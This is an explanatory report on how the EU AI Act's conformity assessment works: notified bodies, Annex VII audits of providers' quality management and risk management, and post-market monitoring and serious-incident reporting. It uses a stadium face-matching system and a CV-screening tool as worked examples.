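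Machinery has already moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Section 2 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation also determines who carries out the assessment. As Jacobs and colleagues note, it requires a third-party assessment of machinery in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. Manufacturers will have a single set of rules, but if the Commission is late, there will be a period without specific requirements for high-risk AI in machinery.

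### Who can become a notified body

A company that wants to assess high-risk AI systems applies to the notifying authority of its member state. The authority examines the company and, if satisfied, informs the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes this notice as confirmation that the company has been verified and designated. The other states and the Commission then have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence.

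Article 31 requires the notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence, so a notified body could not advise the stadium system's provider on how to pass and then carry out the assessment. The provider may still pay for the assessment.

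A notified body must always have enough staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the requirements in Section 2. It can use outside experts, but it needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work.

A designation covers only certain kinds of system. The amendment added a list of codes for products, biometric uses and underlying technologies. To assess the stadium's face-matching system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. A body with experience only in text analysis should therefore not assess it.

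Accreditation, in which a national body confirms an assessor's competence, is the preferred way to prove that a company meets the conditions. For Annex VII, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for companies that certify products, because the procedure involves more than an audit of a management system. Jacobs and colleagues consider the requirements for notified bodies well suited to AI, both in the sectors and under Annex VII. They work for the German accreditation body, which helps to run the system they are judging.

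Notified bodies that already work under the laws in Section A can at first assess the AI in those products without a separate designation, if their existing notification included a check of their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where a sector's law provides for it, they can use a single application for both laws.

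Their status after that date is less clear. Recital 18 of the amendment describes a power to assess AI that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. But Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying, and a recital cannot override an article. A notified body that has applied on time therefore has a good argument that it can keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision, but a manufacturer that relies on its certificate takes some legal risk.

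### Numbers, costs and waiting times

It is unclear how many notified bodies the member states have designated under the AI Act. The number is probably small, because many states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for setting up the authorities that designate them. By 17 June 2026, only nine member states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Twelve had made partial progress, and six had named neither. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some states are behind, and warns of possible bottlenecks for medical devices that use AI.

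Cost estimates are old and rough. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500. That estimate predates the final requirements and the standards, so it is a poor guide to what a notified body will charge to audit a company and test its face-matching software. The Act sets no time limit for completing an assessment.

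Having too few notified bodies can delay certification, as happened with medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, and many devices already on sale needed new certificates under it. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. Certification commonly took more than a year. The EU then postponed the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

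The AI Act should produce a smaller initial rush of applications, because it exempts most systems already on the market and requires notified bodies for only one area of Annex III. But the bodies that assess biometric systems need new designations, and AI in medical devices will add to the work of the bodies that already certify those devices. If an assessment of the stadium system took a year, its provider would have to apply by December 2026 to launch when the duties begin.

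## The first audit: does the provider have working procedures?

Before the provider of the stadium system can sell it, a notified body will probably have to audit the company's quality management system. The auditors check whether the company has the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires, and whether its staff follow them. The provider of the CV tool uses internal control, so it has to check the same things itself.

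The best guide to how auditors will work is the certification of management systems, which has used similar methods for decades. Spain has also simulated a conformity assessment in its regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developers of high-risk AI, according to the *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* from AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI.

### The application

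The audit begins with an application. Under point 3 of Annex VII, as the European Commission reproduces it, the provider must submit:

- its name and address;
- a list of the AI systems that the quality management system covers;
- the technical documentation for each of those systems;
- documentation of the quality management system, covering all 13 aspects in Article 17;
- a description of the procedures that keep the quality management system adequate and effective;
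- the declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.

The technical documentation makes the application more useful to an auditor than policies alone would. If the stadium system's provider also sells a version for concert halls under the same quality management system, the application must contain the technical documentation for both. The auditor can then, before meeting anyone from the company, read a procedure for testing new versions and look in the documentation for tests done according to it.

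There is no common form. In its *Guía evaluación de conformidad*, a guide to conformity assessment, AESIA expects each notified body to design its own, with at least the contents above. The guide cites Spain's notified body for medical devices, which already has a form for assessing quality management systems.

### From documents to interviews

Annex VII requires the notified body to determine whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, but it does not prescribe a method. Point 3 mentions no interviews, visits or minimum number of days. The provider's duty to give access to its premises appears only in point 5, which covers surveillance after approval. Because that duty is "for assessment purposes", a notified body can argue that it also applies to the first audit. A provider would gain little by refusing a visit, because the notified body can withhold approval if it lacks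 evidence.

The usual method comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that audit and certify management systems. The standard is not part of the AI Act, but it is likely to shape these audits because of another standard, which European accreditation bodies recommend for Annex VII. That standard is for product certifiers, and it refers to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for audits of management systems.

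A checklist from SADCAS (2023), an accreditation service in southern Africa, sets out what ISO/IEC 17021-1 expects of a certification body. The initial audit has two stages. For the stadium system's provider, it would run roughly as follows:

1. In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation and talk to staff to find out whether the company is ready. They check whether it is planning and carrying out its own internal audits and management reviews. They then report any concerns that could become non-conformities in stage 2.
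2. The company gets time to resolve these concerns.
3. In stage 2, the auditors visit the company to see whether staff apply the procedures and whether the procedures work. They interview people, watch them at work and examine records.
4. At a closing meeting, the auditors present their findings. Each non-conformity must refer to a specific requirement and to the evidence for it. The auditors also have to explain that they saw only a sample, which leaves some uncertainty.
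5. People who did not take part in the audit decide on certification.

Certifiers can make clients pass stage 1 before moving on to stage 2. The *Service description* of TÜV NORD CERT, a German certification company, requires clients to resolve any concerns before stage 2. If the company cannot establish that a client is ready, it ends the certification process.

Splitting the audit into two stages saves time because auditors avoid interviewing developers about a procedure that nobody has written. But the company also learns the auditors' concerns and agrees the dates of the visit in advance, so it can tidy its records and coach its staff. Auditors can limit the effect of this preparation by choosing on the day of the visit which records to open and whom to interview.

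An ISO audit also has a different purpose from an audit under the Act. Its objectives include determining whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations. But according to a note to the standard, reproduced in *Section 9* (2021) by IAS, a US accreditation body, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". A notified body working under Annex VII has to decide whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17, which is a question of legal compliance. It can borrow the two stages, but it has to do more than conclude that the company is well organised.

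### What ISO/IEC 42006 and prEN 18285 add

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It deals mainly with the auditors, who need to understand AI well enough to judge what they see. The certification body must also allow enough time for the audit. A notified body could sensibly use the standard when choosing a team to audit the stadium system's provider. Following it does not prove that the notified body meets the Act's conditions in Article 31, and the standard was not written to check compliance with Article 17.

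The draft European standard prEN 18285 is closer to the Act. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, a project page from the German standards body, describes it as a set of procedures for both internal control and assessment by a notified body. The standard is mainly for providers preparing for or carrying out an assessment. According to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), it will list the types of evidence each requirement needs, advise notified bodies on how deeply to audit and how to sample, and include report templates. VDE, a German technical association, sells consulting on the subject and stresses the standard's value to notified bodies more than DIN does.

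Such a standard could make audits more consistent, because Annex VII lets each notified body decide how many records to open and how many people to interview. Like other standards, it would be voluntary, so a notified body could not refuse approval just because the provider chose another method.

### Three questions about any procedure

An auditor can ask whether a procedure exists, whether it is adequate and whether staff use it. The Act does not set out these questions, but they closely match an audit team's tasks in the SADCAS checklist. The team examines the organisation's policies, procedures and records to determine whether they meet the requirements and whether the organisation has put them into practice and maintains them effectively.

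| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure exist? | An approved and dated document that staff can find in its current version | A draft that nobody has approved |
| Is it adequate? | A comparison of its steps with the legal requirement and with the provider's own AI system | A polished template written for another kind of product |
| Do staff use it? | Records made during the work, interviews with the people who do it, and observation | Records written shortly before the audit |

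Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose two developers at the CV tool's provider have always checked each other's training data for errors. They do it well, but nobody has written it down. This counts as a procedure under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of the risk management standard prEN 18228, because its definition includes undocumented procedures. But Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions, so the habit alone is not enough. If both developers leave, the checks will probably stop.

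A company can also faithfully follow an inadequate procedure. For example, it might have a written instruction that "the team reviews the tool for bias every month" and minutes showing that the meetings take place. If the instruction does not specify which groups of applicants to compare, which data to use, or who must act if the team finds a difference, the auditor should record a non-conformity even though the staff followed it.

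Adequacy is the hardest thing to judge, because the auditor has to understand the product. Anyone can check that a document is dated and signed, but it takes knowledge of face recognition to notice that a test procedure uses well-lit portraits while the cameras in the stadium film moving crowds in the evening.

An auditor may struggle to establish at a first audit whether staff use a procedure, because a new procedure leaves few records. For one workplace safety scheme, TÜV NORD CERT checks at stage 1 that the management system has been in force for at least three months. Annex VII sets no minimum period. The provider must have used its procedures for design, data and testing to develop the system, so those should already have produced records. The auditor has to wait for the repeat audits to check whether staff use the procedures that start only after the sale.

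### Auditing the conformity procedures

Several of the 13 aspects in Article 17 concern how the provider ensures that it complies with the Act. Providers can easily write these procedures in general terms, so the auditor needs to test them on particular decisions.

Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance that covers conformity assessment and changes to the AI system. A document that only promises to "comply with all applicable law" is useless. An adequate strategy for the stadium system would classify it as remote biometric identification, explain why the provider needs a notified body, and set out how the provider meets each requirement in Section 2.

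To find out whether staff use the strategy, the auditor can check the records of a past business decision. Suppose the sales team proposed a version of the system for the police last year. If staff followed the strategy, there should be a record that someone checked the version's classification and assessment route before the company signed a contract.

The provider needs a procedure for deciding whether a change to the software requires a new assessment. An auditor can check this procedure by choosing a version from the developers' release history and asking for the decision that went with it. The release history includes any changes that nobody assessed, which would be missing from the provider's file of change decisions.

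Small changes need particular attention because their effects can add up. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's analysis of the draft of EN 18286, providers must document the cumulative impact of changes they plan in advance to a continuously learning system. Effects can also add up in a system that does not keep learning. If developers lower the similarity score that triggers an alert by one point in each of ten updates, no single update looks important, but together they could greatly increase the number of innocent visitors whom stewards confront.

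**Responsibilities.** Article 17 also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. An organisation chart shows that the framework exists, but the framework is adequate only if the people named have the knowledge, time and authority to carry out their responsibilities. The auditor might ask a manager and a developer separately who decides whether to go ahead with a launch if the software fails a test the evening before. If the manager names the head of compliance and the developer names the head of sales, the framework is not working. The auditor might also ask for an example of a release that the responsible person delayed. If the company has never delayed a release, it may be very good at development, or its controls may be ineffective.

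**The declaration of conformity.** The provider signs the declaration after the assessment, so there may not be one to inspect at a first audit. The auditor can check who will sign it, which results that person must see before signing, and how the provider will keep it up to date. Records from the provider's earlier products can show whether it has followed a similar procedure before.

This procedure matters most where there is no notified body, as with the CV tool, because the signature is then the last check before the sale. The signature provides some protection if the signatory has read the test results and can refuse to sign, but none if a director signs because the launch date has arrived. The provider must also be able to show later what it checked. AESIA's guide advises providers to document the entire internal control process and keep the record available for the market surveillance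 authority.

### Auditing risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to have a risk management system. The provider must use it to find and deal with the risks that remain after meeting the requirements in Articles 10 to 15, on matters such as data, oversight and accuracy. Article 17 makes the risk management system part of the quality management system, so the notified body examines the procedure at the first audit. It examines the results for a particular AI system when it reviews the technical documentation.

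The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the risk management process to run throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. Before the sale, the provider has to identify risks, estimate them, choose measures and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the sale, the provider feeds monitoring data back into the process. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It therefore covers the risk that a CV tool marks down older applicants, but not the risk that a recruiter reads the ranking fairly and then rejects them out of prejudice.

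**Identifying risks.** The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Most companies will list them in a risk register, with one entry for each risk. An auditor can easily see that a register exists, but seeing what is missing from it is much harder. AESIA's *Guía de gestión de riesgos* (2025), a non-binding guide to risk management, points out that a risk nobody has identified is left out of the whole process. It recommends listing the system's components, then the threats to each component, then the risks that could result.

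The auditor can check the register against what staff already know. Support staff may have heard complaints from pilot customers, and developers may know of cases where the software fails. If several people describe a problem that is missing from the register, staff are not using the procedure properly. The auditor should also check that the register covers foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a tool designed for office jobs to rank warehouse workers. The provider must also consider whether its system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Omitting this would be a clear gap for a CV tool that employers use to select apprentices.

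**Estimating risks.** The draft of prEN 18228 treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. AESIA's guide gives the example of an AI system that recommends employees for promotion. It multiplies a probability score from 1 to 3 by an impact score from 1 to 5, and the provider in the example accepts a result of up to 4. The risk that the system discriminates between employees scores 3 on both scales, which gives 9, so the provider must act.

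Multiplication makes such scores look more exact than they are, since the guide describes the evaluation as qualitative and subjective. On its scale, a risk with an impact of 3 or 4 is acceptable only if its probability is 1, or "improbable". A risk with an impact of 5 can never be acceptable, however rare it is. Many serious risks are therefore acceptable only if the provider can justify calling them improbable, so an auditor with limited time should concentrate on the evidence for that rating.

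**Choosing measures.** Article 9 requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it then adds controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. If the stadium system's cameras produce poor matches at night, its provider should try to improve the software before it writes a warning in the manual. An auditor can check whether the provider followed this order by asking which design changes it considered and why it rejected any of them.

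Measures can also conflict. Deleting applicants' ages from the data may remove one source of bias but make it harder to check whether the tool treats older applicants fairly. Article 9 requires the provider to consider such interactions.

Some ordinary business responses to risk, such as buying insurance, do not help here. AESIA's guide explains that transferring a risk in this way is by nature suited to risks for the organisation. Insurance may protect the CV tool's provider from the cost of a lawsuit, but it does not help an applicant the tool has rejected.

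**Judging the remaining risk.** The provider must judge both the risk that remains from each hazard and the overall risk from the system. Checking that each risk in the register is below the threshold is not enough for the overall judgement. A CV-screening tool might put applicants at a small disadvantage for career breaks, foreign degrees and part-time work. Each disadvantage may look acceptable alone, but an applicant who moved abroad and raised children may face all three.

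### One risk from the register to the sign-off

The example below shows a complete record for the CV tool. The figures are invented, but the scale comes from AESIA's guide. Since the provider uses internal control, one of its own employees reviews the file first. A market surveillance authority could ask for it later.

The provider trained the tool on earlier hiring decisions. In those decisions, recruiters tended to prefer applicants without career gaps, and the tool learned to do the same. Applicants who took time off to raise children, care for a relative or recover from an illness get lower scores, even if they are equally qualified.

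1. **Register.** A developer notices the pattern and enters it in the risk register. The entry describes the cause, the people affected and the harm, which is that recruiters may never read a qualified person's application.
2. **Estimate.** The team creates 2,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in a pair are the same except that one contains a break of 18 months. The application with the break scores 6 points lower on average, out of 100. The team rates the probability of harm at 3 and the impact at 3, for a total of 9. The company's threshold is 4.
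3. **Limit.** Before changing anything, the team records that it will call the risk improbable only if the average difference falls below 1 point.
4. **Measure.** The developers delete the field that records gaps and retrain the tool. The difference is still 4 points, because the tool can infer a break from an applicant's graduation year and total years of work. They then remove the dates as well and have the tool assess only relevant experience.
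5. **Test.** The team repeats the comparison on the new version with fresh applications. The difference is 0.7 points, and the tool's overall accuracy remains within its limit. The probability falls to 1 and the impact stays at 3, so the score is now 3.
6. **Information.** A difference of 0.7 points can still decide a close ranking. The instructions tell employers about it and advise them to read applications just below their cut-off.
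7. **Sign-off.** The head of compliance reads the report, accepts the remaining risk in writing with reasons, and approves that version for release.

The failed first attempt is among the most convincing parts of the file because it shows that the test could detect a problem and that the team acted on a bad result. A company that writes its records after the fact is more likely to describe a measure that worked the first time.

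A file can have all the same headings and be worth very little:

| Step | A file that would pass | A file that is only paper |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Describes how career breaks lower scores and who is affected | Contains one entry called "bias" |
| Estimate | Rests on 2,000 paired applications | Rates the risk "low" without giving a reason |
| Limit | Has a date before the final test | Is missing, or has a date after the final test |
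| Measure | Identifies a change in the software | Refers to the company's policy on fairness |
| Test | Covers the version that the company will sell | Covers an older version, or does not mention career breaks |
| Sign-off | Gives reasons for accepting this risk | Accepts all 60 risks on the same afternoon |

A reviewer who only ticks off headings would pass both files. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to trace the sign-off to a test report, the report to a version of the software, and that version to a change that a developer can explain. The reviewer should also ask a developer about a recent problem and then look for it in the register. Staff at a company with a paper file often cannot answer such questions, because the person who wrote the file never spoke to them.

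Even the good file supports only a limited conclusion. The team tested breaks of 18 months, so a five-year break might still lower the score considerably. The examination of the technical documentation covers whether the test was broad enough and whether 1 point was a suitable limit.

### May an auditor question what the provider accepts?

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. The provider runs the risk management system, so it makes the judgement first. The draft standard prEN 18228 would require the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify an acceptable level. An auditor who finds a risk too high therefore has no official figure to rely on.

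On a narrow view, the auditor checks only that the provider set criteria, applied them and recorded the result. This makes audits more predictable and leaves the decision with the company that knows the product and is responsible for it. But it would also let a provider set its threshold at 14 out of 15 and accept almost everything.

On a broader view, the notified body may also reject the judgement itself. This fits the Act better. Article 9 belongs to Section 2, and the notified body may certify an AI system only if the system conforms to that section. It could not do so if it had to accept whatever the provider considered acceptable. The broader view does not allow auditors to impose their own tolerance for risk, however. They need a reason that they can tie to the Act or to the evidence, such as one of these:

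- The provider had no criteria when it accepted the risk, or changed them after seeing the results.
- The evidence does not support its estimate of how probable or severe the harm is.
- A further improvement in design was technically feasible, and the provider did not make it.
- Comparable products do much better, so the provider has ignored the state of the art.
- The remaining effect would itself be unlawful.

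Threshold systems can let a provider stop before it has made every feasible improvement. In its example, AESIA's guide allows the provider to stop adding measures once the score falls to the threshold of 4. But Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. If a simple change to the CV tool would cut the remaining difference from 0.7 points to 0.1, the provider should make it, even though a score of 3 is already below the threshold.

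A provider also cannot treat a risk as acceptable if its effects would be unlawful. Women take more career breaks than men to care for children, so a tool that gives people lower scores for such breaks can put women at a particular disadvantage. Under EU equality law, this can be indirect discrimination unless it is objectively justified, and a low score in a risk register does not justify it. The draft of prEN 18228 has an annex on fundamental rights, with a part on setting criteria for interferences with them, so the finished standard may give auditors more guidance.

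Auditors and providers will still sometimes disagree about how many errors are acceptable. Suppose the stadium system's provider accepts that stewards will confront 40 innocent visitors at each game, and the auditor thinks no one should tolerate more than 10. The auditor can ask how the provider arrived at 40, whether it considered how a confrontation affects the visitor, and how many banned people the system would miss if it sent fewer alerts. If the provider has good evidence on all of this and other systems perform no better, the auditor has weak grounds for refusing approval, because the Act leaves the choice of an acceptable number largely to the provider.

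### How small providers may simplify

A company with eight employees cannot run the same quality management system as one with 8,000. The Act has two rules that account for company size, and they cover different companies.

Article 17(2), as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap companies scale down how they implement the 13 aspects, but they must still cover all of them.

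Article 63 goes further and lets some providers comply with "certain elements" of the quality management system in a simplified way. Originally, only microenterprises, the smallest class of company, could use this option. The amendment extended it to all SMEs, including start-ups, to make compliance easier for more innovators, according to its recitals. Small mid-caps and SMEs with partner or linked enterprises cannot use it. A start-up that belongs to a large software group therefore does not qualify, however few people it employs.

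The European Commission's *Article 63* requires the Commission to identify in guidelines which elements a company may simplify, without lowering the level of protection. Simplification does not exempt a provider from Articles 9 to 15, or from the rules on monitoring and serious incidents in Articles 72 and 73. A small provider of a CV tool therefore still has to find out whether career breaks lower the tool's scores, and address the problem if they do.

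The company can mainly reduce its administrative work. Its quality management system might be a single document with 13 short chapters, and its risk register might be a spreadsheet. One person might be responsible for several areas, if the document makes this clear. The company would need a dated decision with reasons for accepting the remaining risk from career breaks, but it would not need a risk committee to make that decision.

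An audit of a small company can be shorter without being weaker, because there are fewer documents to read and the auditor can interview everyone who works on the product. According to AESIA's guide, notified bodies must take a provider's size into account to limit the burden on small companies, and must reduce their fees in proportion. But a provider's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Five people can develop a tool that ranks a million applicants a year, and those applicants need the same protection as if a large company had made it. The auditor should therefore accept a simpler procedure only if it would still catch the same problems.

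In a very small company, the person who accepts a risk may also have written the software, which makes mistakes harder to notice. The company could address this inexpensively by having an outside specialist review the most serious risks before release.

### The decision

After the audit, Annex VII requires the notified body to notify the provider of its decision, including the conclusions of the assessment and the reasons for the decision. To make the decision useful, the notified body would give specific reasons, for example that the procedure has no criteria for accepting risks and that the auditors found three accepted risks without a recorded reason. If it wrote only that "risk management is insufficient", the provider would have difficulty knowing what to fix.

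ISO/IEC 17021-1 offers a model for reaching the decision. According to the SADCAS checklist, the certification body must confirm that the client has effectively corrected all major non-conformities, but it needs only an acceptable plan for minor ones. If it cannot verify the correction of a major non-conformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. Annex VII does not distinguish between major and minor non-conformities or set a six-month limit, so a notified body that uses these rules is following certification practice.

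To sell the stadium system, the provider needs both approval of its quality management system and a certificate for the AI system's technical documentation. The provider must keep applying the approved quality management system and must tell the notified body if it plans to change that system or add another AI system to the list. The notified body then decides whether the approval still holds or a new assessment is needed.

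## Auditing procedures for monitoring and serious incidents

The provider's procedures for monitoring the system in use (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73) start only after the sale. At a first audit, the provider of the stadium system may have only the written procedures to show.

### The monitoring plan

Article 72, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements in Section 2. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and does not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces that use the system.

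The provider must base this monitoring on a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can read it before the sale. A plan to "review customer feedback regularly" is too vague to audit. A better plan for the stadium system would have each stadium tell the provider after every game how many alerts there were and how many the stewards rejected, broken down by camera and lighting. It would also set the rejection rate at which a named person must investigate.

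The provider usually depends on its deployers for such data. If the plan relies on figures from the stadiums, the auditor should ask for the contract clause that requires the stadiums to send them, and for a sample of the data from a pilot customer.

The word "actively" matters most for the CV tool. An applicant whom the tool ranks too low because of her sex sees only a rejection, unlike a visitor wrongly stopped by stewards, who knows that something went wrong and can complain. The tool can therefore discriminate every day without the provider receiving any complaints. The provider will find out only if it compares scores between groups. Comparing scores by ethnicity requires sensitive personal data, which the Act lets providers and deployers process to detect bias only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. An auditor should ask how the plan deals with this, because a provider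 that never makes the comparison may never learn of an incident it would have to report.

The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe the template as voluntary and explain that this lets providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, auditors will see plans in many different formats. The date is also late for the stadium system, because a provider that wants its certificate by December 2027 will probably have to submit its plan to the notified body before the template exists.

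Providers of AI in products under Section A of Annex I can build the monitoring into a system they already run under the law for that product, if the protection is equivalent. The same applies to financial institutions that provide AI systems for uses such as credit scoring.

### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49):

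- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms. Harm to health is serious if, for example, the person has to go to hospital or suffers a temporary impairment of a body function. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. An incident causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even when a person makes the final decision. In the draft's example, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then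 considers only the remaining candidates.

The draft sets a much higher threshold for fundamental rights and would require a report only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The law firm Freshfields interprets this as excluding one-off and minor issues (*EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

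The definition in the Act contains no such threshold. The draft bases it on the word "serious" in "serious incident", which is reasonable, since the Act was presumably not meant to cover every small breach of data protection law. But the same draft gives the first purpose of reporting as letting authorities identify harmful patterns early. If providers have to report only large-scale infringements, a provider must find the pattern before the authority hears of it. Ten providers could each leave one wrongful detention unreported as an isolated case, and no authority could connect them.

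### Who must report, and by when

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, it should use the deployer's business location, according to the draft guidance. Deployers must also inform the provider and the authorities. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it passes reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that protect those rights.

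The latest date for a report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Limit after awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the general rule, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A provider that finds the link on day 4 and waits until day 15 is therefore late, and a procedure that gives only the 15-day limit is inadequate. Where time is short, the provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

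The two-day limit for widespread infringements could apply to the provider of the CV tool. The term covers, among other things, breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where the provider is established. A French provider whose tool marks down women in Germany and Spain might therefore have two days to report the incident rather than 15. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is uncertain whether equal treatment at work counts, and a cautious provider would plan for two days.

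It is also unclear whose awareness starts the reporting period. Under Article 73(2), the period runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that the deployer's awareness can start the period even if the provider has heard nothing, or that it matters only when the deployer cannot reach the provider and has to report in its place. The draft guidance mentions only the provider when it sets out the time limits, but refers to "provider/deployer" in its passage on critical infrastructure. The second reading is fairer to providers, who cannot report incidents they don't know about, but it is safer to plan for the first.

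Under the new Article 75(1a), providers that the AI Office supervises, such as one that built its CV tool on its own language model, report to the AI Office instead, within the same time limits. The AI Office then informs the authority in the provider's home state. Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the authority where the harm occurred, so a Spanish authority might not hear directly about an incident in Spain caused by an Irish provider's tool. An auditor should check that the provider's procedure names the right recipient, because a company that sells several AI systems may have to report to different bodies.

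### After the report

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include updating software involved in the incident, changing log files and overwriting training data.

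This can conflict with a developer's instinct to fix the fault at once. If the stadium system's provider installs a new version the morning after an incident, the change may protect the next visitor but destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The provider can fix the fault and keep the evidence if it saves a copy of the old version and its logs, informs the authority, and then installs the fix. An auditor can check at the first audit whether developers can restore an earlier version exactly.

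The provider must also cooperate with its notified body "where relevant". The draft guidance starts to explain when cooperation is relevant, but the sentence breaks off after "is considered relevant if".

### Where other laws already require reports

Article 73 limits some providers' duty to report serious incidents to infringements of fundamental rights, because other laws already cover the rest. For medical devices, this limit applies to all serious incidents. If an AI system misreads a scan and a patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law. If the system systematically performs worse for one ethnic group, the manufacturer may also have to report under the AI Act.

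The same limit applies to the uses in Annex III if the provider has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. The draft guidance applies it to AI in critical infrastructure because cybersecurity and resilience laws already require operators to report disruptions. But those laws bind the operator of a power grid, not necessarily the software company that supplied its AI system. Article 73(9) refers to the provider's duties, so a software company with no such duty should not assume that it is exempt. If the draft's broader view prevailed, the two-day deadline for infrastructure would rarely apply to the systems it seems to have been written for.

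Other products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, get no exemption, and their manufacturers may have to report the same incident twice. The draft also lists machinery among these products, but it was written before machinery moved to Section B. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft reporting form has a field for reports made under other laws, so that authorities can see how the same event is being handled elsewhere.

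### The state of the guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its draft and the reporting form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. The amendment left Article 73 unchanged, but the draft predates the new reporting line to the AI Office and the postponement of the high-risk duties. Several of the draft's lists are unfinished, and it leaves the overlap with other laws to a later document.

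An auditor can use the draft to find weak points in a procedure, but should not record a non-conformity only because the provider departs from the draft, for instance by answering an authority after 30 hours instead of within 24.

### Auditing a procedure that nobody has used

An auditor can learn a good deal about whether a provider's incident procedure would work even if the provider has had no incident. The Act does not prescribe how to check this, so the methods below apply ordinary audit practice to Article 73.

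In a walk-through, the auditor describes an invented incident and asks the staff to show what they would do, using the actual forms and software. The person responsible should be able to open the reporting form, find the contact details for the relevant country's authority, and retrieve the logs from the day of the incident. Walk-throughs often expose small practical faults, such as a shared mailbox whose password only a former employee has.

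A simulated incident goes further because the staff do not know when it will come. With the management's agreement, the auditor sends an invented complaint to the support desk and measures how long it takes to reach the person who decides on reports. The complaint should sound like a customer's and leave out phrases such as "serious incident under Article 73", so that the support staff have to recognise the incident themselves. Someone in the company must know about the exercise so that no false report reaches an authority.

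Complaint logs show how staff handle real events. Even a new product has usually had pilot customers, and the provider may have older products. The auditor should choose complaints from the original support inbox, not from the provider's incident file, and ask who considered whether each one was a serious incident.

The auditor can interview a support employee, a developer and the head of compliance separately, and ask each of them who decides whether to report an incident, who replaces that person during holidays, and on which day the reporting period starts. If the support employee believes it starts when head office confirms the incident, the company will miss reporting deadlines even if its written procedure is good.

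All of these methods measure whether the provider is able to report an incident, but they reveal less about whether it is willing to. A real report may bring an investigation and frighten customers, and reporting an invented incident carries neither risk. The auditor can look for indirect evidence of willingness, such as whether the person who decides what to report also has a sales target, and whether the company has ever disclosed a fault that nobody else had noticed.

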